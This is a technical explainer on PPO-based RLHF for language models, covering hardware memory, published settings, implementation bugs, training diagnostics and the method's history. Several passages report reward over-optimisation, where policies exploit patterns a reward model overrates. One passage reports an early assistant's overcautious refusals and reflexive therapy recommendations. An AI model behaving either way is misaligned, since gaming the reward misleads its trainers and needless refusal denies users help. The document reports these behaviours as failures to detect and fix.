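GAE adds to the problem. In a 1,000-token response with λ = 0.95, the error at the last token reaches the first with a weight of about 6 × 10⁻²³, so updates to early tokens depend almost entirely on the critic's predictions rather than the actual result. Using λ = 0.999 raises the weight to 37%, and λ = 1 passes on the whole result with all its noise. A critic that can predict the outcome partway through is therefore most useful in long tasks, but long tasks are also where it is hardest to train. Shen and colleagues find that dropping the critic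 doesn't solve the underlying problem, because a single score for a long response is often too coarse to show which steps mattered.

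## Running the training: hardware, settings and warning signs

A PPO run with four 7-billion-parameter networks needs about 252 GB of GPU memory before it generates any text. Most of that goes to the policy and the value model, because training a network takes eight times as much memory per parameter as keeping a frozen one.

### Where the memory goes

Mixed-precision training does most of its arithmetic with 16-bit numbers and keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, so that rounding doesn't erase very small updates. The Adam optimiser also stores two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient.

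| Stored for each parameter | Trained network | Frozen network |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weight | 2 bytes | 2 bytes |
| 16-bit gradient | 2 bytes | none |
| 32-bit copy of the weight | 4 bytes | none |
| Adam's two running averages | 8 bytes | none |
| Total | 16 bytes | 2 bytes |

With 7 billion parameters each, the policy and the value model take 112 GB apiece, and the reward model and reference policy take 14 GB apiece. (DPO's two networks take 126 GB.)

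The total leaves out activations, which are the intermediate results that backpropagation needs, and the generation cache. The cache stores two vectors per layer for every token so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text each time it adds a token. The 6.7-billion-parameter model of Stiennon and colleagues had 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. At 2 bytes per number, its cache takes about 0.52 MB per token. A 512-token post with a 48-token summary needs 0.29 GB, and generating 256 such summaries at once needs 75 GB.

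An H100, a common data-centre GPU, usually has 80 GB, so four would hold the networks if the software could divide them perfectly. The 2024 reproduction by Huang and colleagues used machines with eight H100s and ZeRO Stage 2, in which each GPU keeps a full copy of the 16-bit weights but only an eighth of the gradients and the optimiser's data. Each trained parameter then takes 2 + 14/8 = 3.75 bytes per GPU. Their largest networks had 6.9 billion parameters, so the two trained ones would take 52 GB per GPU and the two frozen ones 28 GB. The total of 80 GB leaves no room for activations, which probably explains why the team moved the reward model and the reference policy to the CPU's memory for this size.

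ZeRO Stage 3 splits the 16-bit weights too, which brings the four 7-billion-parameter networks down to 31.5 GB per GPU. The GPUs then have to fetch weights from one another for every layer, which is especially slow during generation. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the documentation for PPO in the open-source library TRL, describes a default setting that gathers the policy's weights on each GPU before generating. Turning it off allows the use of a policy too large for one GPU but slows generation.

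Three methods save memory with less overhead and are worth trying first. Gradient checkpointing discards most activations and recomputes them during backpropagation. Gradient accumulation processes a batch in small pieces and updates the weights once at the end. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) freeze the original weights and train small added matrices, which cuts the policy's 112 GB to little more than 14 GB.

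### Why generation takes so long

Generating a 1,000-token response takes 1,000 runs of the network, one after another, because each token depends on the tokens before it. A training pass can process the same 1,000 tokens together because they already exist.

Each generation step also has to read all 14 GB of a 7-billion-parameter policy's weights from memory. An H100 reads about 3.35 TB per second, so a step takes at least 4.2 milliseconds and the whole response at least 4.2 seconds. The arithmetic for one token takes only about 0.015 milliseconds, so a GPU generating a single response spends almost all its time reading memory. Generating many responses together lets one read of the weights serve all of them, but the cache limits the batch size because it grows until it fills the memory. A batch also isn't finished until its longest response is.

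Current systems therefore generate responses with software designed for serving models, such as vLLM, which wastes little cache memory and starts a new response as soon as another ends. The training software sends it the updated weights after each batch. OpenRLHF and verl, two open-source libraries for larger runs, work this way.

Generation and training can take turns on the same GPUs or run on separate ones. On separate GPUs, they can run at the same time only if generation uses a slightly older policy. The probability ratios then no longer start at 1, and the KL penalty's gradient is biased.

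### What runs have cost

Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days to train their 6.7-billion-parameter policy with PPO. Training ran for a million episodes, so each summary of at most 48 tokens took about 28 GPU-seconds.

Ouyang and colleagues report that PPO took 60 petaflop/s-days for the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT. One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second. Supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, and pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640. PPO used about twelve times as much compute as supervised fine-tuning but less than 2% as much as pretraining. These figures count operations, so they understate hardware time if GPUs are often idle during generation.

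Small runs can waste hardware too. In their 2023 walkthrough, Huang and colleagues ran OpenAI's 2019 summarisation code on a rented eight-GPU machine at $31.21 an hour. The run used only about 30% of the GPUs' capacity, took almost four days and cost about $3,000.

### Published settings

| Setting | Ziegler and colleagues | Stiennon and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues (2024) |
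|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 2 million | 1 million | 256,000 | 1 million |
| Batch size | 1,024 (style), 512 (summaries) | 512 (1.3B), 256 (6.7B) | 512 | 512 |
| Passes per batch | 4 | 4 | 1, in 8 minibatches | 4 |
| Policy learning rate | 1.41 × 10⁻⁵ (style), 7.07 × 10⁻⁶ (summaries) | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ (1.3B), 7 × 10⁻⁶ (6.7B) | Searched for each size | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| β | 0.03 or 0.1, or adaptive | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
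| λ | 0.95 | 0.95 | Not stated | 0.95 |
| Clipping range | 0.2 | Not stated | 0.2 | 0.2 |

InstructGPT made a single pass over each batch, with one update for each of eight minibatches, or about 4,000 updates over the run. The 2024 reproduction made four updates per batch and about 7,800 in all. Each response contributed to one update in InstructGPT and four in the reproduction. Both runs went through their prompts about eight times, with new responses each time.

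The learning rate is the setting most likely to ruin a run. Ouyang and colleagues tried rates from 2.55 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.55 × 10⁻⁵ on their two smaller policies. Without pretraining data mixed in, every run above 8.05 × 10⁻⁶ diverged. Yet Stiennon and colleagues had trained a policy of similar size at nearly twice that rate, so a rate that is safe for one set-up may not be for another. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) used only 5 × 10⁻⁷ for a 7-billion-parameter policy.

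Ouyang and colleagues tested other settings on their 1.3-billion-parameter model. They tried five batch sizes from 64 to 1,024, and people preferred the results from a batch size of 512. Training beyond 256,000 episodes didn't help. Human ratings were best with β at about 0.01 to 0.02, and poor at 0 and 2.

Ziegler and colleagues' adaptive β also depends on the batch size. Their code multiplies the clipped error by the number of episodes in the batch divided by 10,000. With 1,024 episodes, this factor is about 0.1, as in their published formula, but with 64 it is only 0.0064, so β changes much less after each batch.

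The 2024 reproduction is a sensible starting point for a new run. Huang and colleagues used one learning rate for all three stages and three model sizes, repeated each run with four random seeds, and published their code and logs, including the failures. A new task will probably still need its own search over the learning rate and β.

### Implementation details that change results

Adam's small constant, ε, has a large effect, though papers rarely mention it. It caused the difference in probability ratios between the two versions of Adam described earlier. PyTorch in effect multiplies ε by √(1 − 0.999ᵗ) at step t, while the TensorFlow version in OpenAI's 2019 code uses ε unchanged. With ε = 10⁻⁵, PyTorch's constant is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ on the first step, 32 times smaller than TensorFlow's. Weights with small gradients therefore take larger steps in PyTorch early in training.

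To measure the effect, Huang and colleagues trained with both versions of Adam on the same recorded prompts, responses and rewards. After two epochs, clipping affected 2.0% of tokens with PyTorch's version and 0.46% with TensorFlow's. The approximate KL divergence between the old and new policies was six times as large with PyTorch's version. When they implemented TensorFlow's formula in PyTorch, the share of clipped tokens fell to 0.52%, which is good evidence that the formula was the cause. The smallest GPT-2 performed about equally well with either version. With the largest, PyTorch's Adam caused spikes in the divergence from the reference policy, up to 17.5 nats in one run with a target of 6.

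Many programs also use the end-of-text token as padding to make the responses in a batch equally long. Training ignores padding, so it ignores the end-of-text token too, and the model never learns to stop. The 2024 reproduction used a separate padding token, and its final models always learned to end their summaries.

TRL can subtract a fixed penalty from the reward model's score for an unfinished response, instead of giving every such response a score of −1. The penalty always lowers the score, but TRL still takes that score from a position where the reward model's output is meaningless.

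Padding also goes on the left of the text for generation and usually on the right for training the reward model. In the 2024 reproduction, changing the side changed the 6.9-billion-parameter reward model's average score by only 0.0005. A much larger difference would suggest that the network is processing the padding as text.

The training program has to compute log-probabilities at the same temperature it uses for sampling. If the policy is choosing between two tokens whose raw outputs differ by 1, the likelier token has a probability of 73% at a temperature of 1, but 81% at 0.7. A program that samples at 0.7 but computes probabilities at 1 therefore records the wrong probability for every token. InstructGPT's runs avoided this problem by sampling at 1.

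Leaving dropout on causes a similar error. Checking the probability ratios before the first update on a new batch tests for both mistakes. Every ratio should be 1, apart from small numerical differences.

In the 2024 reproduction, summaries from models trained with reward whitening got lower ratings, partly because of their length. At equal lengths, summaries from models trained with and without whitening did about equally well. TensorFlow and PyTorch also calculate variance slightly differently by default. For one set of nine rewards, TensorFlow gives 0.067 and PyTorch gives 0.075, but the difference is negligible over a batch of thousands of tokens.

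### What kept training stable

Zheng and colleagues tested many of PPO's optional parts on a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model. With a basic version of PPO, the reward model's score rose and the training losses settled, but human and GPT-4 judges didn't find the responses better. The policy had learned a few patterns that the reward model overrated. Three other measurements gave better warning: the divergence from the reference policy rose, responses got longer, and perplexity fell. (Perplexity measures how uncertain the policy is about its own tokens.)

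Limiting how far the policy could drift mattered most. Only the KL penalty, with a weight of 0.05, and an entropy bonus kept training stable for long. Zheng and colleagues recommend the KL penalty because changing one of the entropy bonus's limits by 10% made training collapse. Changing PPO's clipping range had little effect.

Earlier work at Anthropic used a KL penalty weight of 0.001 and found that the penalty had no significant effect. This may not conflict with the results at a weight of 0.05, because a drift of 50 nats reduces the reward by only 0.05 points at 0.001, compared with 2.5 points at 0.05.

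Limiting the size of the rewards also helped, but less reliably. Dividing them by a running standard deviation made no clear difference. Normalising and then clipping them kept training stable for a while, but the warning signs kept rising, so this may only have delayed collapse. Similar limits on the rewards, advantages and value loss could interfere with one another when used together.

The value model did about equally well whether it started from the reward model or the SFT model. Training the value model alone before the first policy update gave better advantage estimates and a steadier start. The policy, however, had to start from a supervised model, because its language ability deteriorated severely when PPO started directly from the pretrained model.

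The final recipe, PPO-max, combined normalised and clipped rewards, a KL penalty, a pretrained value model and some pretraining data, and training stayed stable for 10,000 steps. On English prompts designed to test harmlessness, human judges preferred the PPO-max model's responses 62% of the time and the SFT model's 5% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. On helpfulness, they preferred the PPO-max model 44% of the time and the SFT model 30%. The ablations used one model size and focused mainly on stability, and Zheng and colleagues caution that stable training does not guarantee a better policy.

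### Reading the logs

| What the logs show | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| KL from the reference policy jumps within a few batches | Updates are too large | Lower the learning rate or raise it gradually at the start |
| KL stays negative over many batches | The recorded probabilities don't match how the software samples | Match the temperature, and remove any limits on which tokens it can draw |
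| Score rises while human ratings fall | Over-optimisation | Return to an earlier checkpoint and raise β |
| Responses keep getting longer | The reward model favours length, or the policy isn't learning to stop | Compare quality at equal lengths and count end-of-text tokens |
| Entropy collapses | The policy repeats a few high-scoring patterns | Read samples, then raise β or stop earlier |
| Value predictions fit the returns poorly | The value model started badly, or value clipping is too tight for the reward scale | Train the value model alone first, then loosen its clipping |

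**KL spikes.** TRL logs two kinds of KL divergence. `objective/kl` measures drift from the reference policy, while `policy/approxkl_avg` measures the change from one update to the next. A jump in both suggests the steps are too large. The average probability ratio should stay near 1, and Hugging Face treats values such as 2 or 0.1 as signs of a problem.

If the **KL stays negative** over many responses, the samples aren't being drawn from the policy's recorded probabilities. Suppose the policy gives the end-of-text token a probability of 0.9 and another token 0.1, while the reference policy gives each 0.5. The true divergence is 0.37. If a minimum-length rule forbids the end-of-text token, the software always draws the other one, and the measured log-ratio is log(0.1/0.5) = −1.61. At β = 0.05, the KL penalty then adds 0.08 to the reward, so PPO rewards the policy for drifting further from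 the reference. Huang and colleagues suggest that PyTorch's large early steps may contribute to negative KL. Large steps alone can't explain a negative average over fresh samples, so the sampling settings are the first thing to check.

A rising total reward doesn't guarantee better output. TRL's documentation calls this quantity, the score minus the KL penalty, the "ultimate objective" of training and advises that it should keep rising. In the 2024 reproduction, two 1-billion-parameter policies reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85 nats. At β = 0.05, the penalty subtracted about 2.5 and 4.25 points, but their scores rose enough to give them a higher total reward than the other runs. A GPT judge preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time, and some of the summaries ran whole sentences together without spaces.

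A weak reward model probably contributed. Huang and colleagues compared their reward models' choices with GPT-3.5's. The 1-billion-parameter models agreed with GPT-3.5 only about 40% of the time, worse than chance, while the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models agreed 73% and 77% of the time. Raising β can slow over-optimisation, but a poor reward model needs replacing.

Responses getting longer during training doesn't prove that something is wrong, because longer responses may be better. In Stiennon and colleagues' experiments, summaries got longer during PPO, and correcting for length lowered how often people preferred them to human-written ones by about 5 percentage points. Even then, people preferred the larger model's summaries about 65% of the time. In the 2024 reproduction, PPO also beat supervised fine-tuning at every summary length.

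**Collapsing entropy.** TRL's `objective/entropy` sums the negative log-probabilities of the tokens in a response, so it can rise just because responses get longer. `policy/entropy_avg` averages over tokens, so it is a better guide to whether the policy is losing variety.

**Poor value fit** shows up as low explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the variance of the prediction errors to the variance of the returns. Explained variance is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average. If it stays near 0, the value model isn't helping PPO assign credit to individual tokens. The value loss alone is harder to interpret because its size depends on the scale of the rewards.

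### The bug that reversed the reward

It is still necessary to read the policy's responses alongside these measurements. In the best-known example of why, Ziegler and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the reward while tidying their code, and the policy learned to write fluent but sexually explicit text.

Labellers rated these responses throughout the run but had no way to stop it. The researchers were asleep and found the problem only after training had finished. They suggested giving labellers something like the cord that any worker in a Toyota factory can pull to stop the production line.

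A short test run with a known reward would catch this kind of error. If the reward is the number of times a response contains "blue", for example, the word should become more common within a few batches. TRL also prints sample responses and their scores during training, ten times by default. Reading them can show when the highest scores go to bad answers.

### Lost abilities and pretraining data

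The table shows how much PPO lowered InstructGPT's scores on public benchmarks. The results are for the 175-billion-parameter models, with a few worked examples in each prompt.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (questions about a passage, F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage, F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
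| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending, accuracy) | 79.1% | 74.1% | 75.9% | 82.0% |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

On SQuAD, supervised fine-tuning lost about 4 points and PPO another 14. The remedy was the pretraining term that Ouyang and colleagues added to the objective, a version they call PPO-ptx:

$$J_{\mathrm{ptx}}(\theta) = J(\theta) + c\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

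Here z is a piece of pretraining text and c is the weight on the new term. For each minibatch, the software adds c times the pretraining gradient to the PPO gradient, then updates the policy. The team used c = 27.8 and eight pretraining examples for every PPO episode, which doubled the training time. With only four examples per episode, the policy often still got worse at predicting pretraining text during training.

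PPO-ptx recovered all of the lost performance on SQuAD and most of it on DROP and translation, and did better than GPT-3 on HellaSwag. Overall, labellers liked its responses about as much as plain PPO's.

Strengthening the KL penalty instead did not fully restore performance on SQuAD and DROP, and it sharply reduced the reward. The team tested this on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, raising β as high as 2, a hundred times its usual value, with the original GPT-3 as the reference policy. The KL penalty compares the policy with the reference model only on the policy's own responses to the training prompts, so it may do little to protect abilities that those prompts don't require.

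However, mixing in pretraining data lowered results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The share of answers that were both true and informative fell from 75% with plain PPO to 69% with the mix for the 175-billion-parameter policy, and from 52% to 29% for the smallest. Keeping the model close to ordinary text may also have undone some of PPO's improvements.

Zheng and colleagues found a similar pattern on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions. PPO lowered the scores, and adding pretraining data made the drop smaller. Anyone using PPO should run the same benchmarks before and after training, since the reward model's score won't show such a drop.

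### PPO in current libraries

TRL still includes PPO, but `PPOTrainer` is in the `experimental` section, where the interface may change between versions. The code follows the 2024 reproduction. To test it, Hugging Face trained a 1-billion-parameter policy on the same summarisation task with the reproduction's SFT and reward models. GPT-4o mini preferred the PPO summaries 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% for the SFT model's.

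Most of the trainer's defaults match the reproduction, including β, λ, the clipping range, the learning rate and four passes per batch. Several others need attention before a real run:

- The default batch is 8 responses per GPU, or 64 on eight GPUs, while the reproduction used 512.
- Responses stop at 53 tokens, a limit chosen for short summaries.
- The stop token and the penalty for unfinished responses are both off.
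- Adam's ε is 10⁻⁸, compared with 10⁻⁵ in the reproduction, which could make the large early steps worse.

The choice of KL estimator is a less obvious risk. The default, K1, is safer than the alternative, K3, because this trainer subtracts the KL estimate from the reward, and training collapsed when Shah and colleagues used K3 this way. The documentation nevertheless repeats a claim that K3 "appears to be a strictly better estimator".

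The trainer is best suited to learning the method and to small experiments because its configuration has no option for a separate generation engine. OpenRLHF and verl are more practical for long responses or larger policies because they can run PPO with a value model and use vLLM for generation.

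## How PPO became the standard method, 2017 to 2022

PPO and preference training began as separate projects. In June 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that people could train game-playing and robot-control policies by comparing short video clips. OpenAI published PPO a month later, and its tests involved no human feedback. In 2019, OpenAI combined the two by using PPO to tune GPT-2 on human comparisons. By 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic were training general assistants this way.

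### Comparisons in games and robotics

Reinforcement learning had worked best on problems with an exact score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to handle goals that are hard to write as a formula, such as getting a robot to scramble an egg. Having people reward every action would have taken far too much of their time, because a policy may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Instead, people watched two clips of one or two seconds each and picked the better one, which took them three to five seconds. A network learned to predict their choices, and the policy trained on its predictions.

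Each clip contains many actions, so the network predicted a reward for every step and added them up. The total then played the part of a response's score in the Bradley–Terry model. The team also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which gives

$$P(c_1 \succ c_2) = 0.9\,\sigma\Big(\sum_{t \in c_1} \hat r_t - \sum_{t \in c_2} \hat r_t\Big) + 0.05$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the clips and $\hat r_t$ is the predicted reward at step t. The predicted preference can never exceed 95%, however large the gap, so one careless answer adds at most about 3.0 to the loss. OpenAI's later reward models for language left out this allowance and gave one score to a whole response.

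The policies learned most of the standard tasks without access to the true score, using at most five hours of human feedback. People judged less than 1% of what the policies did. The policies also learned new behaviours, such as a backflip, from about an hour of feedback.

Christiano and colleagues wrote that any suitable reinforcement learning algorithm could train the policy. They chose policy-gradient methods because the reward kept changing as new comparisons arrived, and these methods had already worked on such problems. They trained the Atari agents with advantage actor-critic (A2C), a policy-gradient method that uses a value model as its baseline, and the simulated robots with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), PPO's immediate predecessor.

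When a policy explores badly, its clips all look alike, and comparisons between them provide little information for training the reward model. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) addressed this problem by adding human demonstrations. Most later language-model runs also began with supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations.

### PPO as a simpler trust-region method

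Several updates on one batch of experience can move a policy so far that its performance collapses. TRPO, which dates from 2015, prevents this with a limit on each move:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_t\big[w_t(\theta)\, A_t\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_t\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{old}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\big] \le \delta$$

TRPO limits the divergence between the policy before and after an update. To compute the update, it uses a linear approximation of the objective and a quadratic approximation of the limit, then applies the conjugate gradient method.

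In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) wanted a simpler method that was as reliable as TRPO. They considered TRPO complicated, and it did not work with dropout or with a policy and value model that share weights. PPO uses clipping instead of TRPO's explicit limit on how much each update can change the policy, so an ordinary optimiser such as Adam can train the policy. Adding PPO to an existing policy-gradient program takes only a few lines of code.

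The team compared ways of limiting the policy update on seven simulated robotics tasks, running each method three times per task. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result on each task scores 1, clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best version with a KL penalty between successive policies averaged 0.74. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, largely because of a very low score on one task.

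In tests on 49 Atari games, PPO had the highest average reward over the whole of training on 30 games, compared with 18 for ACER, a more complicated algorithm, and one for A2C. Over the last 100 episodes, however, ACER came first on 28 games and PPO on 19. PPO was simpler and learned quickly, but it often finished training with a lower reward than ACER. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), which describes PPO as the default for large-scale reinforcement learning, gives only the results for the whole of training.

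None of these experiments involved text. The robotics policies had two hidden layers of 64 units each. A clipping range of 0.2 worked best for these small networks, and OpenAI later used the same value for the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT.

### The first results on GPT-2

Researchers had applied reinforcement learning to text for years, mostly with automatic scores such as ROUGE and, for translation, BLEU. Ziegler and colleagues instead used a reward model trained on human choices, and started from a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 that could already write fluently. Three labellers compared continuations of each of 1,024 passages of fiction, and the table shows the percentage of passages on which a majority preferred each side.

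| Comparison | Positive continuations | Descriptive continuations |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with 5,000 labels against the untuned model | 88 – 12 | 86 – 14 |
| PPO with 5,000 labels against PPO with a review classifier as the reward | 77 – 23 | Not tested |
| PPO with 5,000 labels against PPO with 20,000 labels | 48 – 52 | 47 – 53 |

The paper's introduction gives only the 86% figure for the comparison with the untuned model. The second row is more informative about human feedback because it compares two policies trained with PPO. The reward learned from five thousand human choices was much better than the classifier, which had learned to recognise positive Amazon reviews. Such reviews are a poor guide to what makes a passage of fiction happy.

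Labellers preferred summaries from the PPO policy trained with 60,000 labels to those from a supervised model 97% of the time for Reddit posts and 80% of the time for news articles. The policy mostly copied sentences from the source, and labellers may have rewarded copying, so these figures are weaker evidence of quality than they appear.

Böhm and colleagues worked on the same problem independently in 2019. Stiennon and colleagues report that Böhm's group learned a reward from human ratings of 2,500 news summaries, and that people preferred the resulting policy to one that optimised ROUGE.

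### Summaries that people preferred to the originals

Stiennon and colleagues returned to Reddit summaries with larger models and closer supervision of the labellers. Labellers preferred summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter PPO policy to the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times the size.

The references were a modest standard, because they were the summaries that Reddit users had attached to their own posts. Labellers gave a perfect score for overall quality to 23% of the references, 20% of summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model, and 45% of summaries from the PPO policy of the same size.

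PPO's summaries were also longer, and longer summaries can cover more of the post. The team had already limited this problem by keeping only references of 24 to 48 tokens. It then fitted a logistic regression that predicted each choice from the two policies being compared and the log of the ratio of their summaries' lengths. Setting that log to zero estimates the result at equal length. This produced the 5-point correction mentioned earlier, which still left the larger policy well ahead of the references. Length explained about a third of the larger policy's lead over the supervised model of the same size.

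The policies had trained only on Reddit posts, but they worked on news articles too. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy's news summaries averaged 5.25 out of 7 for overall quality. A supervised model of the same size, trained on news summaries, averaged 5.40, and its summaries were about 70% longer.

These results don't show that comparisons were a better use of labellers' time than demonstrations. Labelling took thousands of hours, and for a fair test, labellers would have had to spend as much time writing good summaries for supervised training, which the team decided would be too expensive.

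### General assistants at OpenAI and Anthropic

InstructGPT extended the method from one task to the range of tasks OpenAI's customers submitted. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and ranked model outputs for about 33,000. PPO took less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3.

Labellers preferred even the smallest InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, and preferred the 175-billion-parameter version 85% of the time. Part of this gap arose because GPT-3 did not follow instructions by default. When its prompt included examples of following instructions, labellers preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. On tasks such as summarisation, InstructGPT made up facts in 21% of responses, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

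The most useful comparison for judging PPO is between InstructGPT and the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, because both had learned from the demonstrations. Labellers preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time. PPO and the reward model's extra human data both contributed to this margin, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Labellers who had contributed no training data had similar preferences, so InstructGPT had not simply learned the tastes of the labellers who had.

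A month later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described a similar system at Anthropic. Crowdworkers talked with models of up to 52 billion parameters and chose between two responses at each turn. Some asked for help and picked the more helpful response. Others tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful response, and from these choices the reward model learned to score the less harmful response higher.

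Crowdworkers preferred the final assistant's responses to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though Bai and colleagues warn that this comparison may not represent real tasks. Some of their earlier policies had learned to recommend therapy whenever a user expressed any distress. Refusals and stock replies could easily score well on harmlessness, and the data contained few examples of a good answer to a harmful request. The team partly fixed this by training on more requests for help.

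The two companies also found different effects on standard benchmarks. PPO lowered several of InstructGPT's scores, while Anthropic's 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved on almost all of the tests the company ran. Both papers include HellaSwag. OpenAI's model scored below GPT-3 on it after plain PPO, but above GPT-3 when OpenAI mixed in pretraining data. Anthropic's larger models improved on it without that addition.

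Anthropic also kept collecting labels for about five weeks, deploying new policies to crowdworkers roughly once a week and then retraining the reward model and the policy on the larger dataset. A controlled experiment compared two datasets of about 44,000 comparisons each, one entirely from the original model and the other split equally between that model, best-of-n sampling and PPO policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. This is good evidence for labelling the responses of better models, but it doesn't show that those responses had to come from PPO.

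Google used a different method for LaMDA, a dialogue model that it also described in 2022. Bai and colleagues report that Google used supervised learning to train LaMDA both to write responses and to judge them, and that its raters scored responses individually instead of comparing them. Google had therefore built an assistant from human judgements without reinforcement learning. The published results don't show which approach worked better, because LaMDA's data and tests differed from those of InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant.

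### Why these teams chose PPO

The papers give surprisingly little explanation for the choice.

| Work | Algorithm | Stated reason or precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | A2C and TRPO | Policy gradients can handle a changing reward |
| Ziegler and colleagues | PPO | Existing PPO2 code, mostly with its default settings |
| Stiennon and colleagues | PPO | Followed the 2019 work |
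| Ouyang and colleagues | PPO | Followed the summarisation work |
| Bai and colleagues | PPO | "To stabilize RL training", within the summarisation recipe |

The original reason for using policy gradients was that the reward changed while the policy was learning. This was still true in 2019, when the team retrained the reward model during PPO. It soon stopped being true of most runs, because teams began labelling in batches and freezing the reward model for each run. Anthropic chose PPO for its stability, which is a reason to prefer it to an unrestrained policy gradient but doesn't rule out methods that avoid reinforcement learning altogether.

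PPO probably became standard partly because learning from human preferences was already treated as a reinforcement learning problem before it was applied to language models. In a game, an action changes what happens next in ways the policy can't calculate, so learning by trial and error is natural. Several of the same people then applied the approach to text. Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown co-wrote both the 2017 paper on comparisons and the 2019 paper on GPT-2. Alec Radford co-wrote the PPO paper, that GPT-2 paper and the summarisation paper. John Schulman, PPO's lead author, also worked on InstructGPT, and Amodei and Brown co-wrote Anthropic's work in this area.

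OpenAI's researchers already had the code and expertise for PPO in-house. It was probably their default choice, though the papers on language models don't describe it that way. PPO also suited the 2019 design better than TRPO did. The policy and value model shared a network, which TRPO didn't support, and TRPO's more complicated update would have been awkward for a 774-million-parameter model.

PPO's advantage over A2C is that it can reuse a batch of generated text, which matters when generation is slow. But InstructGPT's training made only one pass over each batch, so heavy reuse can't have been essential.

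A more technical argument for PPO is that backpropagation can't pass through a sampled token. This is a good reason to use a method that needs only the score of each response, but PPO is one of many such methods. Another is REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient method, which dates from 1992.

The cost of human labels also made a learned reward attractive. In the style tasks of Ziegler and colleagues, the policy trained on 400 new responses for every human label, and people could not have judged them all. But methods other than PPO can also use a reward model to score any number of responses, so the cost of labels does not explain the choice of PPO.

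### Was PPO necessary?

Best-of-n sampling, in which the reward model picks the best of n responses, was the simplest alternative. It leaves the supervised model unchanged, and there are no learning rates or clipping ranges to choose. Its divergence from the supervised model also has an exact formula:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With n = 64, this gives 3.2 nats. The two main PPO policies of Stiennon and colleagues ended training with KL divergences of 14 and 18 nats from their supervised models.

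The same team compared the two methods and found that, at the same average reward-model score, labellers judged their summaries to be of similar quality, although PPO had drifted further from the starting model to reach that score. The finding is reported in two sentences of an appendix, without the underlying data, and covers only short summaries. Still, it is evidence against the idea that PPO found better responses than simple selection could. Gao and colleagues later also found that PPO drifted further.

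However, best-of-n takes a lot of compute every time it is used. At n = 64, each answer requires 64 generations and 64 runs of the reward model. Larger divergences quickly become impractical, since doubling the divergence from 3.2 to 6.3 nats takes about 1,550 samples per answer. PPO training also takes a lot of compute, but afterwards each answer needs only one generation. For a product with many users, that is a strong practical reason to train the policy.

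Developers could also get that benefit without PPO by generating many responses, keeping those with the highest scores, and fine-tuning the model on them as if they were demonstrations. This needs the reward model but no value model, advantages or clipping. Ouyang and colleagues list two related ideas among their open questions: expert iteration, in which a model repeatedly learns from the results of its own search, and plain imitation of a subset of the responses that labellers had compared. They did not report testing either, so InstructGPT's results can't show that PPO would have beaten them.

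Other researchers had already tried supervised methods, including two dialogue systems that Ziegler and colleagues cite. The first, by Yi and colleagues in 2019, learned rewards from people but smoothed them so that they could be used in supervised learning. The second, by Hancock and colleagues, asked users what it should have said and trained on their replies.

For much of training, the reward in Anthropic's PPO runs rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. Bai and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the best-of-n results from the summarisation work, and conjectured that PPO may change a policy in much the same way as selecting from the initial model's samples. They expected repeated rounds of PPO and labelling to beat best-of-n in the long run, because each round starts from a better policy, whereas best-of-n can only choose among responses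 that the original model produces.

The evidence for the learned reward is stronger than the evidence for PPO. Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n to optimise both ROUGE and their reward models. As n increased, summaries chosen by ROUGE stopped improving sooner, and at a much lower quality, than those chosen by the reward models. The selection method was the same, so the difference came from the score. In the GPT-2 experiments, replacing the review classifier with human choices also made a large difference while the algorithm stayed the same.

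By 2022, two companies had shown that PPO could use a reward model to improve a policy at large scale. The results from 2019 to 2022 do not establish that it was the best way to do this, let alone the only one.

### What the order of discovery means for DPO

"Direct Preference Optimization" appeared in May 2023, after PPO had become the usual method, and presented DPO as a simpler way to reach the same goal. That PPO came first does not show that researchers needed it to develop DPO.

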